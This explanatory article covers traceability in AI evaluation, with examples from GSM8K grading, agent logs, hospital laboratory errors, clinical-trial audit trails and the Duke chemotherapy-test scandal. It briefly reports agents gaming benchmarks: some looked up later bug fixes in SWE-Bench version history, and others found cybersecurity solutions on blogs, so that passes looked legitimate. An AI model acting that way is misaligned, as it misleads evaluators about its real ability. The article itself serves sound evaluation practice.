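# Traceability and audit trails in AI evaluation

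## How an AI evaluation arrives at a reported result

An AI evaluation is a test run on an AI system to support a claim about it, for example that it can solve mathematics problems or that it cannot help an attacker break into a network. Most tests of language models use benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Readers usually see only the final percentage in a table. The steps that lead to it, from designing the tasks to publishing the claim, form the evaluation pipeline. Traceability is the ability to follow a reported result back through those steps to the inputs and decisions that produced it. It depends on records kept along the way, because nobody can tell from a percentage alone which step went wrong.

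Official guidance on the evaluation pipeline is recent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft in January 2026. The accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices in the field as only beginning to emerge. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and government blocs, followed with *Best Practice* (2026), which guides evaluators through the steps in order.

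### One mathematics question from start to finish

GSM8K is a widely used set of school-level word problems with 1,319 test items. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran it repeatedly on Qwen3-8B, a small model with publicly available weights, changing one part of the pipeline at a time. His figures show the size of faults that usually go unmeasured, but they apply only to the setups he tested.

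The pipeline begins with a test item, which consists of the wording of the problem and an answer key, the output that the benchmark counts as correct. If the item's author makes an arithmetic error in the key, every model that solves the problem correctly loses the point. Keys can also become outdated. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a web-search benchmark, Online Mind2Web, in which more than half of the tasks changed in some way within a year.

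Next the evaluator chooses the configuration to test, which consists of the exact model version, the provider or machine that runs it, the software engine that executes it, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. A model's name does not specify these details. Verma cites a 2026 survey by Pape and colleagues, who kept the model weights, prompts and hardware the same and changed only the engine. One model's GSM8K accuracy varied by 16.6 percentage points across five engines.

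The harness is the software that presents tasks to a model, runs it, and collects and grades its outputs. It turns each question into a prompt, the full text that reaches the model, by adding instructions and often a few worked examples. An agent also needs a scaffold, which consists of the prompts, tools and control loop that let a model act over many steps. For a single question, the scaffold is little more than a template. Small changes to the prompt can greatly affect the score. On 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same five worked examples in five different orders, and accuracy ranged from 35.8 to 69.8 percent.

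During the run, the model generates its reply in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, until it finishes or reaches a limit set in the harness. With a limit of eight tokens, Verma's model scored 0.08 percent on GSM8K, because the harness cut off almost every reply before it reached an answer. The same model scored 93.18 percent with a limit of 1,024 tokens. The run produces a log, a stored record of what happened, including settings, messages, outputs and scores. The transcript is the part of the log that shows one model's full exchange on one task.

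The output for our question is a few lines of working that end in a number. Even a correct output can be hard to score, because the model may write "$18" or "18.0", or keep writing after its final answer.

A grader is whatever turns an output into a score: a rule, a test program, a person or another model. For GSM8K, it is typically a short program that picks a number out of the text and compares it with the answer key. Verma stored one set of outputs and graded it three ways. A rule that took the last number in each reply found 1,192 correct answers, or 90.37 percent. A rule that accepted only a number after a set marker found 1,159. A looser rule that searched for phrases such as "answer is" found 720, or 54.59 percent, because it sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the working. Evaluators can re-score outputs like this without rerunning the model only if somebody kept the outputs.

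The accuracy score is the average of 1,319 separate marks. In the run with the 1,024-token limit, 1,229 answers were correct, which gives 93.18 percent. If the questions are treated as a random sample from a larger pool of similar ones, the standard error is √(0.9318 × 0.0682 / 1,319), or about 0.7 percentage points, and a 95 percent interval extends roughly 1.4 points either side. Without that interval, readers may make too much of a one-point lead. When a model attempts each question several times, evaluators also have to choose how to summarize the attempts. If a model solves every question on exactly four tries out of five, its mean accuracy is 80 percent, the share of questions it solves at least once is 100 percent, and the share it solves every time is zero. All three statistics are legitimate, so a table that doesn't name the one it reports is close to useless.

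The last step is writing the result in the report, for example "Qwen3-8B scores 93 percent on GSM8K." The most common fault in such a sentence is that it leaves out the test conditions. Verma argues that a result should always be reported with its conditions, but his own book shows how hard this is. One chapter gives a strict accuracy of 92.04 percent at a limit of 512 tokens, and the next gives 87.87 percent under a strict rule at the same limit. Both figures are printed with the same model, test set, engine and decoding method, so a reader cannot tell from those lines which step differed.

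### The same steps for an agent

An agent works on a task by taking many actions, such as searching the web, running code and editing files, and each action depends on the result of the one before. Kirgis and colleagues divide an agent's run into inputs, execution and outputs.

Inputs are everything the agent has before it acts: the task instructions, the scaffold with its tools and stopping rules, and any standing instructions from the model's provider. Because the benchmark, the scaffold and the provider each supply some of these inputs, it can be hard to reconstruct what the agent received. The inputs can also conflict. In one evaluation, the benchmark's prompt included an instruction to abstain when unsure, while the scaffold's prompt encouraged the agent to return as much as possible.

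During execution, the model produces some reasoning and a tool call, the environment returns a result or an error, and the cycle repeats, sometimes thousands of times. SWE-Bench tests whether agents can repair bugs in real software. Some agents looked up a later version of the code in the project's version history, where the bug was already fixed, and a pass earned this way looks the same as any other.

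The outputs are the final submission, its grading, and the reason the loop stopped. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute found that they had underestimated models on a cybersecurity test because some runs ended in refusals. The grader counted these as failures, so a model that refuses a task gets the same zero as one that cannot do it.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that how an agent succeeds matters, because a benchmark is meant to predict behaviour elsewhere. This seems right at least for the SWE-Bench case, because a newly discovered bug has no future repair for the agent to look up.

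### Four properties that people confuse

Traceability concerns where a result came from. It differs from reproducibility (whether a new run gives the same result), transparency (who can see the materials), and validity (whether the test measures what its makers claim). A result can have any one of these four properties without the others.

A company might privately test a commercial model's mathematical skill with the token limit set to eight, and store every prompt, setting, output and score. If the provider later withdrew the model, an auditor given access to the records could still trace the near-zero score to the token limit. The result would be traceable, even though outsiders could not see the records, nobody could repeat the test, and the score would not measure mathematical skill. Even if the model were still on sale, a second run might not match the first word for word. The International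 Network warns that outputs vary even at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests.

A reproducible result can still be wrong. Verma scored a model on MMLU by reading the probabilities of the answer letters at the first position of its reply, although the prompt format did not reliably put the answer there. The result was 21.10 percent, about what guessing would give, while three compatible methods gave between 75 and 77 percent. Two teams using the same closed software package with this fault would get matching scores. If the package returned only a percentage, neither team could trace the score to the fault, and their agreement would make them more confident in it.

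Verma also published a result that is transparent but cannot be tied to a particular file or rerun exactly. He compared a model called Qwen3-14B with a compressed copy of it and found that the copy solved five fewer of 164 programming problems. He disclosed that his notes do not preserve the exact revision of the compressed file and that he did not repeat the comparison with other random seeds. A difference of five problems in one run is weak evidence that compression did any harm.

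An evaluation can also be valid without being traceable. An expert might write fresh, well-chosen questions, mark the replies carefully by hand and then throw the papers away. Some programmes deliberately give up some traceability to make their results more valid. PYMNTS reports in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* that NIST keeps the test data in a new programme hidden from models in advance, to get more rigorous results than public benchmarks give. Hidden questions protect against contamination, where a model has already trained on the test, but they leave outsiders less to inspect.

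Validity is probably the weakest of the four in current practice. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half of which either used a contested definition of what they set out to measure or did not define it. Good records would let a critic see that problem sooner but would not fix it.

### Logs and audit trails

A log records what happened in a run. An audit trail is a chronological record of who or what created, changed or deleted each item, including the answer key, the grading code and the log itself. Reviewers use it to reconstruct events.

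Suppose the grader marks "18.0" wrong because the answer key has "18". The run's log contains the output, the key and a score of 0. A week later, an engineer changes the grader to accept decimals, re-scores the stored outputs and overwrites the old scores. The log now contains a score of 1, with no record of the earlier score. An audit trail would include the engineer's name, the date, both versions of the grader, both scores and ideally the reason for the change.

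The International Network recommends both kinds of record, though under other names. It tells evaluators to keep full logs of the tested model and of any model that acts as a judge. Separately, it tells them to document each revision of the test procedure, including what they changed, why, and how the change affected results. An evaluator who tries twenty prompts and reports the best one may have flawless logs of all twenty runs, but without the record of revisions, a reader sees only one run and doesn't know it was selected.

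### The metrologists' definition

Metrology, the science of measurement, defines traceability more strictly. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), in *2.41 metrological traceability*, treats it as a property of a measurement result. A "documented unbroken chain of calibrations" must connect the result to a reference, and each calibration adds to the result's uncertainty. Calibration here means comparing an instrument with a standard whose value and uncertainty are already known. (Machine-learning researchers use the word for the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) do in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*.) For a shop scale, the chain might run from the reading to an inspector's test weights, then to a national laboratory's standards, and finally to the definition of the kilogram. The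 documents must carry forward the uncertainty added by each comparison.

JCGM cautions that a traceable result may still contain mistakes, and that people also use the word "traceability" alone to mean the recorded history of a document or a sample. A well-documented AI evaluation is traceable in that historical sense, but hardly ever in the metrological sense, because there is no reference for the chain of calibrations to end in. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) derives the word "benchmark" from a physical reference of this kind, the mark that land surveyors used for measuring elevations.

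A benchmark score is a count of correct answers, and Possolo, Bruce and Watters explain in *Metrological Traceability* that a count needs a standard for what is being counted. When a technician finds 63 neutrophils among 100 white blood cells, the number is meaningful only given a standard for what a neutrophil is, such as a varied set of images with a list of identifying features. "Correct answer" needs a standard in the same way, and each benchmark supplies its own through its key and its grader. Verma's stored outputs contained 1,192, 1,159 or 720 correct answers depending on the grading rule. Human annotators or another AI system write what evaluators call "reference answers", as *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes, so these answers are themselves products of the pipeline.

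It is harder to establish what the count represents. Temperature scales are comparable because they are anchored to natural phenomena, such as the freezing point of water. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) looked for similar anchors in 210 safety benchmarks. Only 79 grounded their definitions or measures in an established framework, regulation or social standard, and few attempted a traceable calibration. They identify MEDFAIR as an exception because it links its fairness measures to established measures of clinical performance. For most of the others, nobody knows whether halving a toxicity score, for example, would halve the harm to users.

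A reference is still possible. Possolo and colleagues accept that a property without a physical unit can be traceable to a standard that its community recognises. Their example is the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, which consists of ten minerals and a scratch test. AI evaluators could try a similar approach, using a frozen set of tasks and an agreed grading procedure. At present they tend to change the standard. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the evidence behind forecasts of AI progress, found that new versions of a benchmark did not always preserve the scale of the old ones, and that test protocols also changed.

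## Why recorded steps make an error findable

When a score looks wrong, an evaluator who kept the output of every step can check those outputs one at a time. If one step's output is right and the next step's is wrong, the error occurred in the later step.

### Halving the search

The GSM8K evaluation described above has about eight steps: choosing the questions, configuring the model, building the prompt, generating the reply, extracting an answer from it, comparing that answer with the key, computing the average and writing the claim. A reviewer can start in the middle, with the replies. If they are complete and correct, the error is in one of the last four steps. She then checks the marks and, if those are wrong, the extracted answers. If a reply ends with "18" and the extracted answer is "3", the extraction rule is wrong, and she has found the error in three checks.

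Each check halves the number of suspect steps, so a pipeline of k steps takes about log₂(k) checks. Electronics technicians use the same method. *Half-Split Method of Troubleshooting*, a page from a US Army manual, states that it reduces the measurements by about half for an eight-stage circuit. That slightly overstates the reduction, because if the fault is equally likely at every stage, tracing the signal from the start takes 4.4 checks on average, and the half-split method takes three. The advantage grows with length. For a thousand steps, the method takes ten checks instead of about five hundred. Programmers use the same method with Git, a program that stores successive versions of software. Its "bisect" commands search the stored versions for the first one that contains a bug.

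The count of log₂(k) assumes that there is one fault, that every output after it is also bad, and that the reviewer can tell a good output from a bad one. It also assumes that the steps form a single line, which is not quite true of an evaluation because the answer key enters only at the comparison. A mistake in the key does not affect the prompt or the reply, so a reviewer who finds good extracted answers but bad marks has to check both the comparison code and the key.

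Checks also differ in how much effort they take. Recomputing an average takes seconds, while reading 500 replies may take days, so it often makes sense to start with the quick checks even if they split the pipeline unevenly. Verma orders the checks in his troubleshooting guide by the effort they take and by the size of the effects he measured.

### Why a rerun is no substitute

An evaluator without records can run the test again, but a model usually picks its words partly at random, so the reply that went wrong may never recur. Even when Verma repeated a run at temperature zero on the same software, about 0.9 percent of the replies changed. When he switched only the attention backend, the code that carries out one of the model's central calculations, the text changed on 39 to 55 percent of prompts, depending on the model. Scores moved much less, by a little over two percentage points in the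 one comparison with an adequate length limit. A rerun may therefore be enough to roughly confirm a score, but it is a poor way to find out what happened to a particular answer.

The websites and software tools used in a test also change, and providers update and withdraw the models they host. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked three experts to find the cause of failure in logs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. When an agent had searched the web, the experts had to visit the same sites to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. This works only while the sites stay unchanged, but the experts wouldn't need to revisit them if the log included each page as the agent received it.

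### An invented example with 500 questions

Suppose a model answers 500 questions and the harness marks 310 answers correct, a score of 62 percent, which is lower than the evaluator expected. She stored every reply with the extracted answer, the mark and the reason the model stopped writing, so she can sort the 190 rejected replies by cause.

| Cause | Replies | Remedy | Correct answers afterwards |
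|---|---|---|---|
| The extraction rule missed a correct answer | 45 | Fix the rule and re-score | 355 (71%) |
| The answer key was wrong | 5 | Fix the key and re-score | 360 (72%) |
| The length limit cut off the reply | 20 | Rerun these 20 questions | 360 to 380 (72–76%) |
| The model made an error | 120 | None | No change |

The first 50 replies need only re-scoring, because the model had already written the right answer. The 20 truncated replies stop before any answer, so the evaluator has to rerun those questions with a higher token limit. The other questions don't need a rerun, because a higher limit makes no difference to replies that ended on their own. Verma's measurements fit this reasoning. On 512 questions, raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens turned 197 wrong answers into right ones and made no right answers wrong. Once almost all replies could finish, raising it further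 to 4,096 tokens changed only 7 of 1,319 answers, none from wrong to right.

She also has to apply the new rule and key to the 310 answers the harness had accepted, because a looser rule may accept wrong answers and a wrong key may already have rewarded some. The example assumes that she finds no such cases. Verma recommends testing any extraction rule on a hand-marked sample that includes replies with intermediate numbers and malformed endings. Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include the grader's input, scoring instructions and decision, because grading is often a source of variation. With these records, a reviewer can quickly tell a misread answer from a mistaken key.

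If she had stored only the marks, she would have to rerun all 500 questions. Even if she somehow fixed every fault first, the new score would have random noise with a standard error of up to √(0.72 × 0.28 / 500), or about 2 percentage points. The noise is that large if the model has the same 72 percent chance on every question, and zero if it always solves the same 360. Rerunning only the 20 truncated questions adds less than half a percentage point of noise, even if the model has a 50 percent chance on each. A full rerun could easily hide the effect of a small fault such as the wrong key, which lowered the model's score by one point, whereas re-scoring measures that effect exactly.

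### Errors by stage in hospital laboratories

Medical laboratories have long counted their errors by stage. They divide testing into a preanalytical stage, which includes ordering the test, identifying the patient and taking the sample; an analytical stage, in which the laboratory measures the sample; and a postanalytical stage, in which the result reaches the physician.

*Mistakes in a stat laboratory* (Plebani and Carraro, 1997) studied the laboratory for urgent tests at Padua's university hospital, monitoring results in four departments (internal medicine, nephrology, surgery and intensive care) for three months. *Errors in a Stat Laboratory* (Carraro and Plebani, 2007) repeated the study with the same design. Physicians and nurses reported every result that looked wrong, and a laboratory physician visited the departments each day to examine the reports.

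| | 1996 study | 2006 study |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses | 40,490 | 51,746 |
| Errors found | 189 | 160 |
| Error rate | 0.47% | 0.31% |
| Before analysis | 68.2% | 61.9% |
| During analysis | 13.3% | 15.0% |
| After analysis | 18.5% | 23.1% |

A laboratory that checked only its measuring instruments would have examined the stage with the fewest reported errors. Plebani and Piva (2010), in *Medical Errors*, list badly filled tubes, unsuitable containers and mistakes in requesting the test as typical preanalytical problems. Once the hospital knew at which stage errors occurred, it could act there. The review *Errors within the total laboratory testing process* reports that the figure for samples contaminated with infusion fluid fell from 20.6 percent in the first study to 1.9 percent in the second. Carraro and Plebani credited the drop to corrective action. These figures are presumably shares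 of all errors, because all errors combined affected less than half a percent of analyses.

In 2006, staff questioned 393 results, and the laboratory confirmed an error in only 160 of them. An odd-looking result is a good reason to search the record, but it may be correct. Likewise, when AI evaluators look for a fault because a score disappoints them, the score may be correct.

The Padua percentages include only the errors that ward staff noticed, as Westgard's *Errors before the Laboratory* (2007) points out. An instrument that drifted without producing strange results would not appear in the table. *Errors in laboratory medicine*, a review by Bonini, Plebani and colleagues (2002), found that careful analysis of the whole process uncovered substantially more errors than relying on complaints did. Westgard also notes that all the postanalytical errors in 2006 came from one problem in the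 laboratory's information system, so the 23.1 percent represents a single fault that occurred about 37 times.

How often a type of error occurs is also a poor guide to the harm it causes. According to Westgard, 24 of the 46 errors that led to inappropriate care were analytical. Analytical errors made up 15 percent of the 160 errors in the second study, which is also 24, so if his figure is right, every one of them would have affected a patient's care.

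Other hospitals have found a similar order of stages. In *Errors in the Hematology Laboratory at St. Paul's Hospital Millennium Medical College*, Tadesse, Desta and colleagues (2018) attributed 75.5 percent of errors at the Addis Ababa laboratory to the preanalytical stage and 1.9 percent to the analysis. Most of the errors that people noticed arose outside the measurement itself, so a laboratory that recorded only its measurements could not have traced them. There is no reason to expect the same proportions in AI evaluation, but its records should also cover the steps outside the measurement.

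### Where the argument breaks down

Halving the search finds one fault at a time, so a reviewer has to fix that fault and start again to find another. The Git documentation warns that there may be more than one "first bad commit", or stored version that introduces the problem. In the invented example, the pipeline had three faults, and the evaluator found them together only because she read every rejected reply.

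Two faults that cancel out are harder to find, because nobody has a reason to look for them. Suppose that 45 of the 500 questions had leaked into the model's training data, so that it recited answers it could not have worked out, while the extraction rule rejected 45 correct answers to other questions. The score would be the same as if neither fault had occurred. Kirgis and colleagues list real faults that raised scores and others that lowered them. Some agents found the solutions to cybersecurity challenges on blogs, which inflated their scores, while others lacked tools they needed, and adding the tools often improved performance by more than 10 percent. The best protection is probably to inspect a sample of outputs from each step even when the final score looks plausible.

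Some faults come from how steps interact. Verma's near-chance MMLU score came from a mismatch between the prompt format and the scoring method. The same scoring method lowered scores by only 12.6 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 on Mistral-7B, compared with letting the model write out its answer. A reviewer who checked the model, the prompt format and the scoring code separately might have passed all of them. Separate checks can also miss a conflict between a benchmark's instructions and the scaffold's.

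*BugDoc* (Lourenço, Freire and Shasha, 2020) describes a program for finding causes of this kind. A cause here is a combination of settings, such as a certain dataset with a certain method. The combination is a hypothetical cause if at least one failed run had it and no successful run did. It is a definitive cause if every run with that combination fails, including runs nobody has tried yet.

Lourenço and colleagues give the example of a log of six runs of a small machine-learning pipeline. Gradient boosting failed on two datasets and succeeded on a third, so one hypothesis is that it fails on any dataset except the third. However, both failed runs also used version 2.0 of a software library, and all four successful runs used version 1.0. The log fits both explanations, but a reviewer can use it to choose a new run that would distinguish them. Their method, BugDoc, tests new combinations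 in this way, for instance gradient boosting on the first dataset with version 1.0. It assumes that the same settings always give the same result, and they offer no guarantee for intermittent failures. With a language model, each combination would need many repetitions.

If nobody recorded a step, a reviewer can only place the error somewhere between the recorded outputs before and after it. Lourenço and colleagues describe a software company whose sales forecasts suddenly dropped. After a long investigation, the company found that an outside supplier had switched a data feed from monthly to weekly figures. A log that held only the feed's name would not have shown the change. AI research papers often don't name the software engine that ran the model. Verma cites a survey by Pape and colleagues of 9,018 papers whose authors had run language models on their own machines. Among the papers that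 released no code, only about 36 percent named the engine anywhere.

A complete record helps only if a reader can recognise the bad step, which is hard when the record is of an AI agent's work. Zhang and colleagues call a mistake decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have turned failure into success. If there are several such mistakes, they attribute the failure to the earliest. Their three experts spent about 84 hours in total looking for the decisive mistakes in 184 failures, and marked between 15 and 30 percent of their judgements as uncertain.

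Zhang and colleagues also tried to automate the search with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In one version, the model had to choose which half of the log contained the mistake, then repeat this with the chosen half until one step remained. On the shorter logs, when given the correct final answer, it found the faulty step 24 percent of the time, compared with 25.5 percent when it read the log step by step and 19 percent for random guessing. Halving had no advantage here, probably because the model was guessing where the mistake lay, whereas a technician at the midpoint of a circuit can measure whether the signal is good.

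Newer models do better but still often fail. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several on the same logs in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. The best result for finding the step with the error was 52 percent on logs averaging nine steps and 39 percent on logs averaging 29. The percentages for the longer logs are consistent with a test set of only 28 logs, so the ranking of the models means little. Naming the responsible agent was easier, and the best model did so correctly in 82 percent of the longer logs. Some of the models' apparent mistakes may be due to errors in the reference answers, since the experts who wrote them were often unsure.

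Finally, every step can work as intended in a test that measures the wrong thing. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that the maintainers of the software projects in SWE-Bench would reject half of the repairs that pass its tests. A reviewer could follow such a repair through the whole pipeline without finding a bad output, because the tests ran properly and the marks match their results. Hospitals have the same problem. Plebani and Piva report that failures to order the appropriate diagnostic test accounted for 55 percent of the breakdowns behind missed and delayed diagnoses in outpatient care. If a physician orders the wrong blood test and the laboratory handles the sample correctly, the laboratory's records will contain no error.

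## Drug trials and the Duke University cancer tests

Regulators approve medicines based largely on a few summary figures from clinical trials. Each figure summarizes thousands of entries that nurses and doctors make at many hospitals, so whoever runs a trial has to keep records that let an inspector trace a result back to individual patients.

The US rule on electronic records, section 11.10(e) of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires "secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails" that record when operators create, modify or delete a record. Because the software writes the entry, the person who makes a change cannot leave it out. A change must not obscure the earlier information, and the organisation has to keep the trail at least as long as the record it covers. Buta, writing on the blog of an association of pharmaceutical engineers, notes that the clause has been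 in force since 1997 and considers it one of the most under-implemented in the field. In his view, many teams log who changed what and when, and think that is enough.

Trial staff use the acronym ALCOA for the qualities of a good record: attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. An attributable record shows who made it, and a contemporaneous one dates from the time of the observation. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common guidelines for drug regulators, lists the same five qualities and adds "complete" in its *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice E6(R3)*, a revision adopted on 6 January 2025. The European Medicines Agency set 23 July 2025 as the date it would take effect, according to *The ICH E6(R3) Guideline* (Kim and Livornese, 2025). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published it as final guidance that September, according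 to The CRC Toolkit, a website for trial staff.

### One blood-pressure reading

Suppose a nurse measures a patient's systolic blood pressure and writes 148 in the hospital chart. The chart is the source record because it holds the original observation. Half an hour later, she mistakenly enters the reading as 184 in the trial's electronic form. The form identifies the patient only by a code, which the hospital can link to a name.

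Three weeks later, a monitor compares the form with the chart. Monitors check a hospital's trial data but take no part in running the trial there. The monitor notices the difference and sends a query. The nurse corrects the form, and the audit trail now has three entries.

| Time (UTC) | User | Action | Value before | Value after | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 09:42 | Nurse | First entry | none | 184 | none |
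| 24 March, 14:05 | Monitor | Query | 184 | 184 | Chart has 148 |
| 24 March, 15:30 | Nurse | Correction | 184 | 148 | Digits swapped |

The last column goes beyond the US clause, which does not mention reasons. ICH wants the trail to show, where applicable, why somebody made a change, and wants corrections supported by evidence from around the time of the original entry. The sponsor is the company or institution responsible for the trial. It should not change the nurse's figure unless it has a good reason, documents the change and has the agreement of the investigator, the physician who leads the trial at that hospital. The sponsor also should not have sole control of the data, because it could then make changes that nobody else would detect.

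The reading is then used to calculate the group's average change in blood pressure. If the patient's pressure was 150 at the start of the trial, the correction turns a rise of 34 into a fall of 2. In a group of 50 patients, that lowers the average change by 0.72. ICH asks sponsors to keep such calculations traceable too, so that each reported output can be traced to the program that produced it. An inspector who doubts the average can go from the published table to the program, then to the data, and then through the audit trail to the patient's chart.

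She cannot trace the reading further back than the chart. If the nurse used a cuff that was too small and the true blood pressure was 140, every record will still show 148.

Under the guideline, nobody should switch off the audit trail. Staff may edit it only in rare cases, such as when a patient's personal details were included by mistake, and they must log the edit. The rules become stricter after unblinding, when the analysts learn which patients received the drug. Any change to the data after that should be exceptional, and the sponsor should document it, get the investigator's authorisation and disclose it in the trial report. An AI evaluator who changes a grader after seeing the scores is in much the same position as the unblinded analysts, because she knows which changes would improve the results.

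### How much checking is worthwhile

Comparing every entry with its source means paying people to read charts from every hospital in the trial. Critics object that this is expensive and finds little that matters. They may be right about typing errors. Suppose a trial has 200 patients in each of two groups, and the change in blood pressure varies between patients with a standard deviation of 15. Staff mistype one reading in a hundred by 20 points, too high as often as too low. The standard deviation then rises to √(15² + 0.01 × 20²), or 15.13. A monitor who checked all 400 readings would find about four errors, and correcting them would improve precision about as much as adding four patients to each group.

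ICH recommends matching the amount of checking to the risk. Monitors should verify the data that matter most, such as those behind the trial's main result and the patients' safety, and may check the accuracy of reported data by sampling. If a hospital mistypes 5 percent of its entries, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one error, and the monitor can then check more. ICH also recommends analysing the data from all hospitals together, which can expose a hospital whose readings vary suspiciously little. The guideline doesn't include measurements of what complete checking costs or finds, so its acceptance of sampling is based on the judgement of the regulators and companies that wrote it.

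Sampling works less well for rare errors with serious consequences. A sample of 60 from 400 entries has a 15 percent chance of including any particular entry, so it makes sense to check every report of a severe side effect. Sampling also can't catch mistakes made after data entry. If an analyst swaps the names of the two groups, every reading still matches its chart, but the trial's conclusion is reversed. Researchers at Duke University in North Carolina made errors of this kind in the analysis behind a set of cancer tests.

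### Tests that chose a patient's chemotherapy

In 2006, Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke published a method in *Nature Medicine* for predicting which chemotherapy drugs would work for a patient. It used microarrays, chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes in a sample. Baggerly and Coombes (2009) describe the method in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines*. The Duke team took a panel of cancer cell lines (tumour cells grown in laboratories) and picked out those most sensitive and most resistant to a drug. They then selected the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups and used them to build a model that classified a patient's tumour as sensitive or resistant.

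Most of the tests used the NCI-60, a panel of 60 cell lines for which the US National Cancer Institute (NCI) publishes data on every chemotherapy drug in use. A method that worked on this panel could therefore have produced a test for almost any of these drugs. By August 2009, 212 papers had cited the original article.

Duke also began treating patients based on the tests. The Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), a report the NCI commissioned after the affair, covers three trials, one in breast cancer and two in lung cancer. The trials enrolled 127 of a planned 467 patients. The report's appendix gives February 2007 as the start of the first trial, but its introduction dates all three launches between October 2007 and April 2008.

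Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes were statisticians at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, where colleagues wanted to use the method. The raw data were public, and Duke had posted its software. But the two statisticians had no record of how the Duke researchers had prepared the data for the software, including which cell lines they had used, how they had transformed the numbers and which label belonged to which column. The two groups exchanged questions and answers from November 2006 until June 2007, when communication broke off with the results still unexplained.

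### Tracing the reversed labels

For the drug doxorubicin, the Duke paper reported a test on 122 leukaemia patients, 23 of them sensitive and 99 resistant. The study that had supplied the data listed 94 patients as sensitive to a closely related drug and 28 as resistant. The totals matched but the proportions were almost reversed. This first clue led Baggerly and Coombes to suspect that somebody had swapped the labels.

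Potti and Nevins replied that the labels were accurate and posted a data file. It had a row for each of 8,958 genes and a column for each of 22 cell lines and 122 patients, but the rows and columns had no names. Baggerly and Coombes had to work out from the numbers which cell lines the file contained. By experiment, they found that somebody had taken logarithms, rescaled each row, reversed the logarithm and rounded to two decimals. They applied the same steps to the public NCI-60 data for the 22 cell lines they thought the Duke group had used, then compared every row of one table with every row of the other. All 8,958 rows had a perfect match, which identified the cell lines. One of those labelled "sensitive" was NCI/ADR-RES, whose name stands for "adriamycin resistant". Adriamycin is another name for doxorubicin, so the labels were the wrong way round.

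The patient data had other faults. Only 84 of the 122 columns were distinct, because some patients appeared two, three or four times. One patient appeared four times, once as sensitive and three times as resistant. The Duke group published a correction in 2008 with a new list of 95 samples, but only 80 were distinct, and six appeared under both labels. At least 29 of the 80 were labeled resistant but would have been labeled sensitive in the original study.

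A model trained on reversed labels recommends a drug to the patients least likely to benefit from it. The equivalent in AI evaluation would be a yes-or-no test with every answer in the key swapped, so that the best model ranked last. Baggerly and Coombes compared published figures, gene lists and data files for several drugs, and every drug they could check in more than one source had its labels reversed in at least one.

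### Tracing the shifted gene list

The test for cisplatin, another chemotherapy drug, came from a separate panel of 30 cell lines. The published gene list for the test had 45 entries, each for a probe that measures a gene's activity. Baggerly and Coombes drew a heatmap, a grid of colours that shows how active each gene is in each cell line. The grid showed almost no pattern, but it would have split into two clear blocks if the genes on the list had distinguished sensitive from resistant lines.

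They had already found several gene lists from the same group that were off by one row, so they moved every entry down a row and drew the grid again. This time the grid split clearly. For instance, the software had selected the gene in row 98, but the published list named the one in row 97.

To confirm this, they had to find out which of the 30 cell lines the Duke group had used. They guessed ten resistant and seven sensitive lines from the pattern in the grid, ran the Duke software on them and matched 30 of the shifted genes. They then tried every possible change to the status of a single line and kept the best one. Dropping one line raised the matches to 36, and dropping a second raised them to 41. This left nine resistant and six sensitive lines, the same numbers as in the published article, and the software now reproduced the article's heatmap exactly.

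Even after the shift, the software did not produce four of the entries, which were for the genes ERCC1, ERCC4 and FANCM. The Duke article had cited these four as a biological reason to trust the test, because cancer cells that repair their DNA well can resist cisplatin. Two of the four came from a different model of microarray, so the data behind the test could not have included them. Baggerly and Coombes could show that the four entries did not come from the analysis, but not how they got onto the list.

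### Other faults

A later article from the same research presented a heatmap for temozolomide, a melanoma drug. Baggerly and Coombes recognised it as the cisplatin heatmap, which they had just worked hard to reproduce. The journal then printed a replacement heatmap with 150 genes, although the article described a 45-gene signature.

The group also made a mistake when combining predictions for several drugs. For four drugs with probabilities a, b, c and d of working, it calculated a + b + c + d − abcd. For two drugs that act independently, the probability that at least one works is a + b − ab, but this formula does not extend to four drugs in the way the group assumed. If each drug has a probability of 0.5, the group's formula gives 1.94, which is impossible because no probability can exceed 1. The correct answer is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 0.94. All the group's results exceeded 1, and it rescaled them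 to run from 0 to 1. The article did not state the rule, but Baggerly and Coombes recovered it from formulas left in the spreadsheets. They could not have seen it in a file that contained only numbers.

They could not reconstruct everything. For the drug cyclophosphamide, a European study had reported predictions with an area under the curve of 0.943, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The closest approximation they could produce gave 0.348. The cell lines listed for this drug were also the wrong kind of evidence, because cyclophosphamide becomes active only after the body processes it and so has no direct effect on cells in a dish.

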